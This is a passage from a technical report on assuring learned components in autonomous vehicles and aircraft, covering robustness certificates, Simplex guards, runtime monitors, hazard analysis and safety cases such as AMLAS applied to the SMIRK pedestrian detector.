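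"There is a pedestrian in this image" has no agreed mathematical definition, so most proofs about perception start from a particular image that a person has labelled. These proofs, called robustness certificates, show that the network's answer for that image stays the same as long as no colour value of any pixel changes by more than ε. If ε is 1/255, each value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

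One group of problems in the competition used a simplified version of YOLO, the family of detectors to which SMIRK's network belongs. Entrants had to prove that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. For the braking car, a proof like this would cover slight camera noise, but not the next image, in which the pedestrian has taken a step.

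Some certificates cover camera movement, but only by tiny amounts. The MetaRoom group, from indoor robotics, includes shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The braking car, by contrast, moves almost 1.4 metres between images. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticises robustness research for often limiting changes to a mathematical distance, when the practical problems are rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

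Networks that are easy to certify tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used recent training methods to produce classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5 per cent for changes in that range. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent of these images correctly. A wider network raised the accuracy at 2/255 to 85.4 per cent but lowered the certified share to 60.3 per cent, partly because more than twice as many checks ran out of time.

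Another way around the missing definition is to have a second network generate the images. In one group of problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then estimates the distance from the picture. Together, the two networks have only five inputs, so a tool can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance over a whole range. The winner proved that it did in eight of the 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. This is much closer to what the braking car needs, but the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and someone would still have to show that these include everything a real camera might see.

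### Do the methods scale?

The National Academies committee wrote that certification methods "do not scale to large, deep neural networks" and cover only very restricted kinds of attack. If "large" refers to the number of parameters, the 2026 results contradict the first claim. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But 18 is a small sample, and some of the properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

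The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winning tool left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the input set, and on how complicated the network's other functions are. For example, a program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more units that could be on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove. A wider input set has a similar effect, so a tool may verify a huge network for a change to one pixel but fail to verify a small network for a change in the weather.

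The committee's second objection still holds for perception, where the sets of inputs that tools can handle remain far smaller than the variety of real streets. For controllers with a few physical inputs, tools can now check complete properties in seconds or minutes, so the committee's conclusion that developers are forced to rely on testing is too pessimistic. That conclusion is still right for the pedestrian detector, whose miss rate on the road has to be measured by testing, although a certificate can rule out some failures near known images.

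## Can conventional safeguards contain the errors of a learned component?

Nobody can prove that the pedestrian detector works on real streets, and no feasible amount of testing could show that it meets the strictest targets. Engineers can still try to build the car so that the detector's mistakes hurt nobody. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this the safe use of AI and contrast it with "safe AI", the attempt to make the AI itself trustworthy. They think engineers and regulators put too much effort into safe AI.

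One argument for conventional safeguards is that people can trust ordinary critical software because its engineers know exactly how it works, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. Engineers should therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and have another component, a guard or runtime monitor, check it during operation. If they fully understand the guard, and it can always keep the system safe, the safety argument does not depend on the network. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that reducing an AI model's risks by adjusting the same model "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Its general rule is that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design must include another that compensates for it.

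In an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside an agreed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can tell when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, regardless of what the network flying it does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a shuttle bus on its own track doesn't have to recognise other traffic.

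Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a guard does not get harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify the guard again when they change that controller. This would greatly help with learned components, because a new version otherwise invalidates much of the earlier testing. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

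### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in a form that amounts to

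u = u_complex if the predicted next state is in S, otherwise u = u_simple

where u is the command that reaches the brakes or motors and S is the set of safe states. S has to leave out states that are harmless now but lead inevitably to harm. Hobbs and colleagues' example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop.

Suppose a learned controller chooses the braking car's speed, and the car is approaching a wall at 50 km/h. S contains the states in which the distance to the wall is greater than the stopping distance, which is 19.0 metres at this speed. The decision module checks the learned controller's command ten times a second. At 21 metres from the wall, the learned controller commands a steady speed. A tenth of a second later the car will be 19.6 metres away and will need 19.0 metres to stop, so the module lets the command through.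 If the learned controller instead commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car will also be 19.6 metres away, but at its higher speed it will need 19.7 metres to stop. The module rejects this command and the simple controller brakes.

The car starts in S, and at each step either the module has checked that the next state is also in S, or the simple controller takes over while the car can still stop. The car therefore never hits the wall, whatever the learned controller commands. But this proof assumes that the module has accurate values for the distance, the speed and the grip of the road. On a wet road where the car needs 31 metres to stop, the same module would brake too late.

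The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

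The difficult part is calculating S. If engineers make it too large, the simple controller may take over when it can no longer recover. If they make it too small, the simple controller takes over needlessly and the vehicle loses the benefit of the complex one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by preparing several simple controllers and calculating in advance where each can recover. During operation, the decision module combines these results to suit the situation. The researchers tested the method on a path-following robot, in simulation and on hardware. It kept the robot safe when they introduced faults, and it contained the errors of a controller that had learned by imitation. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of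 the time available.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command. A safety filter changes it only as much as safety requires, usually with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If a command breaks this condition, the filter calculates the closest command that satisfies it.

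For example, a learned controller might command a robot x metres from a wall to move towards it at speed u. With h = x, h changes at the rate −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γx. If γ is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second from 4 metres away, but only at 0.5 from 1 metre away. The filter therefore leaves a command of 1.5 metres a second unchanged at 4 metres and cuts it to 0.5 at 1 metre, so the robot slows down as it gets closer and never touches the wall.

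This robot can change its speed instantly. For a car, h must also account for speed and limited braking power, and according to Jäger and colleagues, finding a valid h for nonlinear systems with such limits is an open problem. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. The calculation may take too long, or conflicting constraints may leave no acceptable command. Hobbs and colleagues praise these filters for their smooth, small corrections. However, Jäger and colleagues, who prefer Simplex, warn that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch the correction on and off rapidly and wear out the machinery.

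### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Both methods need a trustworthy measurement of the vehicle's position. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that obtains this measurement without a neural network. Engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built the system on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the company's project page. The aircraft steers by a neural network's estimate of its position relative to the centreline, which the network makes from camera images. The main requirement for TaxiNet, a Boeing network with the same task, was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

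Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. The preferred monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity. Another finds the centreline in camera images with conventional edge and pattern detection, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. If both are unavailable, the last one works from acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager predicts where the aircraft would come to rest, so it can act before the aircraft leaves the runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications,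 together with proofs that both components are correct.

To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer describes individual runs and gives no failure rates, so the tests show that the design can contain a seriously defective network, but not how reliably it does so.

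### How much does a monitor add?

Suppose the braking car's main channel, from the camera to the brakes, fails in 1 of 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion when the car needs to brake. A monitor checks the channel and misses 1 in 1,000 of its failures. The car then fails to brake in

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

or 1 in 10 million demands. This is a large improvement for a monitor that is itself fairly ordinary.

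Now suppose that 5 per cent of the main channel's failures occur in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. The combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶

which is 26 times worse. Fog now accounts for 96 per cent of the remaining failures, so even a monitor that was perfect in clear weather would hardly improve the total. Engineers call fog a common cause here, because it disables both the component and its safeguard. A radar that reduced the monitor's misses in fog to 1 in 100 would bring the combined rate down to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A different kind of sensor is therefore worth much more than a better version of the same one, if engineers know which condition causes the trouble.

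Developers may not know how often a monitor will miss the main channel's failures. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two diverse systems. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail together, and rare difficult cases do not seem to run out as testers collect more of them. Measuring the monitor's miss rate also takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 failures takes 3,000 failures without a miss. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting those failures takes about 30 million demands, as many as testing the complete car for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. Testers can provoke failures in a simulator instead, but then the result depends on whether they include enough difficult conditions, such as fog.

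A monitor can also raise false alarms. If the learned component fails in 1 of 10,000 demands and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000, there are ten false alarms for every real failure. In a car, each false alarm could cause unnecessary braking.

### Who checks whether the road is clear?

The taxiing monitors work because GPS and a runway database show where the aircraft should be, but no such database exists for pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous vehicle into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which decides what to do. Conventional software can check a planned action against the model, but if the perception network has overlooked a pedestrian, the model omits that pedestrian and the check passes. A monitor that could catch this error would have to recognise pedestrians itself, so the engineers would have a second network with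 the same assurance problem. Cofer raises this difficulty about his own approach, asking whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the component they guard.

Engineers can give the monitor an easier task, such as using radar and conventional software to brake for any solid object ahead without identifying it. In the hypothetical car, such a monitor would catch many of the detector's misses, but on a bend it might also brake for a lamp post straight ahead. The engineers could limit it to objects in the car's predicted path, but then it would not brake for a child about to step off the kerb, who is not in that path yet.

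Emergency braking also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They give the opposing view too, that there may be countless ways to get into danger but only a few possible responses in the last second, essentially braking and swerving. A simple guard might then be enough, if engineers could show that it always chose the right response.

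They prefer to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. An operational system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a thoroughly assured shutdown system stops it if both fail. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception could correct most of the main system's errors gently and leave the emergency brake for the rest. If the main system needs correcting once in 100 hours and the second system handles 99 per cent of these cases, the emergency brake acts once in 10,000 hours, which passengers would probably tolerate. The safety argument depends on the brake, so it doesn't need the two AI systems to fail independently. But the brake has to cope with every remaining hazard, which is the weak point of this approach in a car.

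The 2025 paper concludes that engineers should stop trying to align AI models and use AI safely instead. This is good advice for an aircraft in a fixed block of airspace, but for a car, the earlier report's conclusion that both approaches are needed is closer to the truth. A crude backup is acceptable only if the learned components seldom trigger it, so their accuracy still matters.

### Diverse sensors and checks over time

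Adding sensors helps only if the software combines their data well. The Uber test vehicle in the Tempe crash had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, radar detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. It kept reclassifying her, so it never established her path. Better methods of combining sensor data now exist, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure them.

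A monitor can look for inconsistencies in a learned component's output. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a pedestrian detector from the YOLO family and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. Their rule was that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, although they calculated that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. In 100 scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one case, glare from a low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and detected that a person close to the car had disappeared.

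Catching 29 of 31 failures means missing 6.5 per cent of them, which is 65 times the miss rate of the monitor in the earlier calculation. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be from about 1 to 21 per cent. The test also favoured the monitor, because it counted a case as a failure when the network broke the rule that the monitor was built to check.

In the two cases it missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. In a simulator, the software knows which objects are real pedestrians. On the road, only another perception system could supply that information, so the original objection applies to the new rule too.

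### Uncertainty estimates

Another approach is to have the network estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The National Academies committee calls such an estimate calibrated if things the network rates 99 per cent likely are true 99 per cent of the time. If the network is too unsure to identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and look again from closer. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the invented car's stopping distance from 19 metres to about 8.5.

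*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines this idea with an integrity check from satellite navigation. A network locates features of the runway in a camera image and predicts the likely error for each. The system then compares the features with the known shape of the runway. If the network predicts a typical error of 2 pixels for a corner, but the other features imply that the corner is 10 pixels from where the network placed it, the system flags the result, because an error that large should occur less than once in a million times. This check needs no second network, but it works only for objects whose exact shape is known in advance, such as runways, and so can't be used for pedestrians.

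Calibration takes relatively little data, but the National Academies committee stresses that the data must closely match the conditions the component will encounter in use. A confidence estimate calibrated on summer data may therefore be too high in November, when warnings are most needed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The committee also wants every learned component to have a novelty detector to warn of unfamiliar inputs. Most such detectors compare the network's internal response to a new input with its responses to familiar ones, so they can miss differences that the network never learned to represent. The two-neuron network, for instance, uses only height, so an adult and a shrub that are both 1.8 metres tall produce the same neuron outputs. A detector that examines only those outputs cannot flag the shrub as unfamiliar.

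Even measuring how well a novelty detector works is hard. Developers can hold back some unusual objects, such as mobility scooters and people in costumes, and count how many trigger the alarm. The result is valid only if these objects are representative of the novelties the system will encounter after deployment. The committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption beforehand, and that the same is true of detectors meant to recognize when a vehicle has left its operational design domain. A good score is therefore a reason to use such a detector, but it does not justify using the measured miss rate as a factor in a safety calculation. The detector in the taxiing system has a suitably limited role. It checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and helps determine when the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The other monitors are responsible for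 keeping the aircraft on the runway.

### A safe fallback

Detecting a failure is useful only if the system can then respond safely. Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. A fail-safe system stops, a fail-operational system keeps running by switching to a backup, and a fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed and with a longer following distance.

The fallback belongs in the calculation too. If the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 failures and the fallback itself fails 1 time in 100, the combined rate is

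10⁻⁴ × (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

or 11 times worse than with a perfect fallback. Engineers who concentrate on the monitor can easily overlook this.

A car can often stop when its learned component makes an error. The hypothetical car takes a little over two seconds to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, and its brakes don't need a neural network. But stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing is dangerous, and a fallback manoeuvre can itself injure someone. A taxiing aircraft can also stop, but it can't safely stay for long on a runway that other aircraft are using.

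An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so if a monitor rejects the network's estimate of the runway's position during a landing, the aircraft needs another way to find the runway or enough fuel to climb away and try again. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a network planned how to avoid other aircraft and a separate planner produced a backup route. The monitoring software predicted the flight paths and selected one of the two plans. The tests again included a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so the monitor did not have to recognise it in an image. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which onboard software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. The backup in such systems has to remain reliable until the aircraft lands, which may take an hour or more, while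 the car's brakes have to work for only two seconds.

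## Do hazard analysis and safety cases still work?

Guards and fallbacks protect people only from dangers that somebody thought of. Engineers use hazard analysis to find those dangers and a safety case to argue that the finished system deals with them. Neither method depends much on how the software was made. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. A pedestrian the system fails to detect is in the same danger whether the mistake came from a programmer or from training. For a similar reason, the FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

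Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the surroundings to completing the safety case. Machine learning makes two of them difficult: specifying how the system works, and verifying that it meets its safety requirements. The other steps still apply, and aviation's remaining safety problems arise in them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover every hazard, and none came from a failure of verification. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor.

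### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, carmakers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the dangerous situation (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). If no rating is zero, the sum of the three gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

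Suppose the invented car's developers follow the SMIRK team's judgement and rate a missed pedestrian S3 and C1, and ghost braking S2 and C3. They rate both hazards E4 because the car meets pedestrians and has traffic behind it on almost every drive. A missed pedestrian then scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B, and ghost braking scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, or ASIL C. The developers would therefore have to take more care to prevent ghost braking than to prevent missed pedestrians.

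This result assumes an attentive driver. If drivers rely on the automatic brake and stop watching the road, a missed pedestrian is rated C3, which raises the total to 10 and the level to ASIL D. The method is useful because it makes developers state such assumptions. It does not explain why a detector would miss someone, and it ranks only the hazards already on the list.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

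In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the parts. They list how each one can fail, what the car would then do and how it could notice the failure:

| Part | Failure | Effect | How the car could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The network reports nobody | The image stays dark or blurred |
| Network | It misses a child | The car does not brake | Only with another source of information |
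| Onboard computer | It finishes a calculation late | The car brakes late | A timer |
| Brakes | Pressure drops | The car needs more than 19 metres to stop | A pressure sensor |

The analysis shows that the car needs a check for a dirty lens, which has nothing to do with machine learning. The row for the network is less helpful, because the network can miss a child even when no part is broken. Low sun and a wet road are not part failures either, so a table like this may never include them, let alone their combination.

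### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, engineers name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the braking car, the software controls the brakes, the camera sends it feedback, and the driver can override it. The engineers then ask how each command could be unsafe, even if every part works as specified.

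The software might fail to brake for a child, brake for a lamp post while a lorry follows close behind, or brake only when the pedestrian is 15 metres away. It might also stop braking too soon, because the invented car's rule starts braking after a single detection but does not cover what happens if the network then loses the pedestrian. A car that began braking at the last possible moment is still doing 32 km/h five metres from the pedestrian, who may by then be partly outside the image. If the software releases the brakes, the car hits the pedestrian even though the network detected them in time and the software followed its rule. The developers need to add a requirement to keep braking until the car stops or the driver takes over.

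STPA covers the driver as well as the machinery, and can find faults in requirements that the other methods assume are correct. However, it gives no probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to rank its many findings by importance. It can identify a wrong output from the network as a cause of harm, but none of the three methods can predict which kinds of child or lighting will lead to that output. That depends on the training data, and engineers have to test the network to find out.

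### Writing a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. A strategy explains each branching, and other boxes hold the context and assumptions. A short case for the pedestrian detector, with invented evidence, could contain the following:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
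| Claim | The detector fails to detect a pedestrian in time in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters |
| Context | Town streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight, on dry roads without snow or fog |
| Strategy | Show that the tests resemble these streets and that the detector passed them |
| Evidence | A survey of pedestrians on these streets, and 30,000 independent encounters without a failure |
| Unresolved doubt | Only 300 of the encounters involved a child |

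By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a failure show only that the detector misses at most 1 child in 100, which is 100 times the limit. The developers could test with more children, restrict the car to streets where children are rare, or leave the decision to whoever approves the car. Deleting the last row would make the argument more persuasive, though the evidence would be the same.

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a complete vehicle that drives without human supervision. It contains long lists of topics, from training data to maintenance, that developers must address or justify leaving out, but it does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. Developers also need an independent assessment and measurements in service that would show when a claim no longer holds. The lists make it harder to forget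 a topic, but people still have to judge whether the evidence on it is good enough.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It explains how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component, in six stages involving 34 documents, datasets and other items. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, and believe they were the first people not involved in developing AMLAS to apply it in full.

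The first stage of AMLAS sets the scope. SMIRK's top claim is that its pedestrian recogniser meets its assigned safety requirements within the operational design domain. AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct, so any hazard overlooked in the analysis of the whole car will also be missing from the safety case.

Next, developers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the learned component, such as SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians. Reviewers from the project's partner organisations formally inspected SMIRK's requirements, which led the team to add requirements to recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance. Inspections still work on text that people can read, such as these requirements, though they may fail on a network's parameters.

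The data stage requires relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data. SMIRK's developers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, varying their appearance, speed, direction and distance, and 100 with cones, cubes and other shapes for which the car should not brake. Children made up 12.5 per cent of the pedestrian scenarios, close to their 12 per cent share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden. But all the scenarios with children were in the verification data, so the training data contained none.

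In the learning stage, developers train the model, record their choices and run their own tests. For verification, engineers who had not worked on SMIRK's network tested it on images not used during development. The last stage is to place the component in the complete system, test that system in realistic scenarios and record the errors.

### SMIRK's results

SMIRK's recogniser has a "safety cage" to prevent ghost braking. Its main part is a second network that tries to reconstruct the image of a detected object. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so the cage rejects it. The verification team obtained these results from 208,884 images:

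| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

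The detector alone produced too many false detections. The cage solved this problem by rejecting all the shapes, but it also raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table is one reason to doubt this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of runs, whereas the limit used in the results is 3 per cent. One of these figures may be a misprint, but if the stricter one is right, SMIRK does not meet this requirement.

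The other reason concerns a construction worker, who was the only man in the verification data. Adding the cage raised the number of images in which he was missed from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the only woman rose from 74 to 87. Nobody in the training data was dressed like him, which may be why the cage rejected him. Almost all these misses happened within 50 metres, where the published counts imply a miss rate of about 8 per cent for him. That is above the 7 per cent limit, but the team applied the limit to the average for all three figures. The cage never re-evaluates an object it has rejected, so one false rejection could stop SMIRK from braking for a person at all.

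The tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 basic scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for any of the shapes. It still hit a pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and braking barely slowed the car from 58 km/h. The tests checked only whether SMIRK started to brake, so these collisions did not count as failures.

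### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which have no fixed set of labelled images to check. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The data requirements apply instead to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. Developers also record the reward function, and testers judge whole sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless even when the sequence is unsafe.

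Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its destination before running out of energy in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it reached the destination in 60.8 per cent, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in 5.4 per cent. These results appeared to satisfy all three requirements.

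The verification team also ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed two requirements. These targeted trials were worthwhile because they revealed a weakness that the random trials had masked. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage and revising the plans.

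Even the random trials were weaker evidence than they seemed. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with the average of 15.5. Many missions could exceed 20 steps and still produce that average. The success rate was 60.8 per cent in 500 trials, but the true rate could easily be 57 per cent, and the drop to 57.6 per cent could be due to chance. A team can follow every stage of AMLAS-RL and still choose a test that does not match the requirement.

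### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025) summarises another of her objections, that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) helps people to present an argument but gives little guidance on checking its content. The paper adds that teams sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made.

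In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades.

Critics also say there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. An effect would be hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare and industries often introduce safety cases together with other reforms. The excellent safety record of airliners does not settle the question either, because their manufacturers mainly demonstrate compliance with detailed standards.

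Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, developed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to such criticism. It requires authors to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim may be false, and either refute each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Authors must also justify each step of the argument with a side claim. In SMIRK's case, the step from a low average miss rate to good detection of people of any appearance would need a side claim that no figure is missed much more often than average. Checking that claim would have drawn attention to the construction worker.

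Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's AV2.0, a driving system in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task. They divide the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into requirements, testing and operation, then into 15 stages of work, and each of these by factors such as people, tools and methods. A complete case would contain at least 150 smaller cases, and they present examples from three areas.

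In one example, the claim that the test planners are suitable rests on their CVs, and a further report confirms that they have the right qualifications and experience. Other claims rest on documents that reviewers or auditors have approved. Pairing each piece of evidence with a check of its quality is useful, but a well-qualified test manager can still leave construction workers out of the tests, and none of this evidence measures how the vehicle drives.

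The published tables have columns for claims, evidence and checks, but none for defeaters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 is still weak at handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice, and that adding doubts could make the diagram massive. Their examples are a small part of the full case, which may address doubts elsewhere. But the examples, as a public test of Assurance 2.0, omit the search for counterarguments that was supposed to distinguish it from older methods.

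Requiring authors to look for doubts still leaves the search to people who want their system approved. Outsiders are more likely to find what the authors overlooked, provided they can see the evidence. Anyone can discover the problem with SMIRK's construction worker because Borg and colleagues published their counts, data and code. Companies may be unwilling to publish this much. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner contributed what.

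## What happens to the evidence when the system or the world changes?

A safety case describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Developers update the software, and its surroundings change too, for example when a school opens or electric scooters appear on the streets. The National Academies committee notes that most safety standards require manufacturers to track versions, and to test and recertify a system when they change it. Repeating all the work after every change would be very expensive, so engineers first identify which evidence still holds.

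### Change impact analysis

Suppose a programmer lowers the braking car's threshold from four seconds to three and a half. In a change impact analysis, engineers list every function that reads this number, every function that uses their results, and the requirements and tests linked to them. The list might include the braking rule and a warning light on the dashboard. The engineers retest both, then rerun a general set of older tests, called regression tests, in case they overlooked a connection. The code that reads the camera doesn't use the threshold, so its test results still hold.

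For a retrained network, this analysis works outside the network but not inside it. Engineers can see that only the parameter file has changed and that the braking rule uses the network's output. They cannot see which outputs are different. In its simplest form, training adjusts each parameter w in small steps:

w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss over the training images, ∂L/∂w is how steeply the loss changes with w, and η sets the size of the step. Adding 500 images of children changes L, which changes the adjustment to nearly every parameter. Developers can retrain only the last layer, but every image passes through it, so any output could still change.

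### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each make 1,000 errors on the same 100,000 test images. If both get k of these images wrong, the new version makes 1,000 − k errors on images that the old one handled correctly. If the two sets of errors don't overlap at all, that is 1,000 new errors. If each version's errors fell at random, k would be about 10. In practice the overlap is usually larger, because some images are hard for both versions. With k = 700, the results are:

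| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 98,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 700 |

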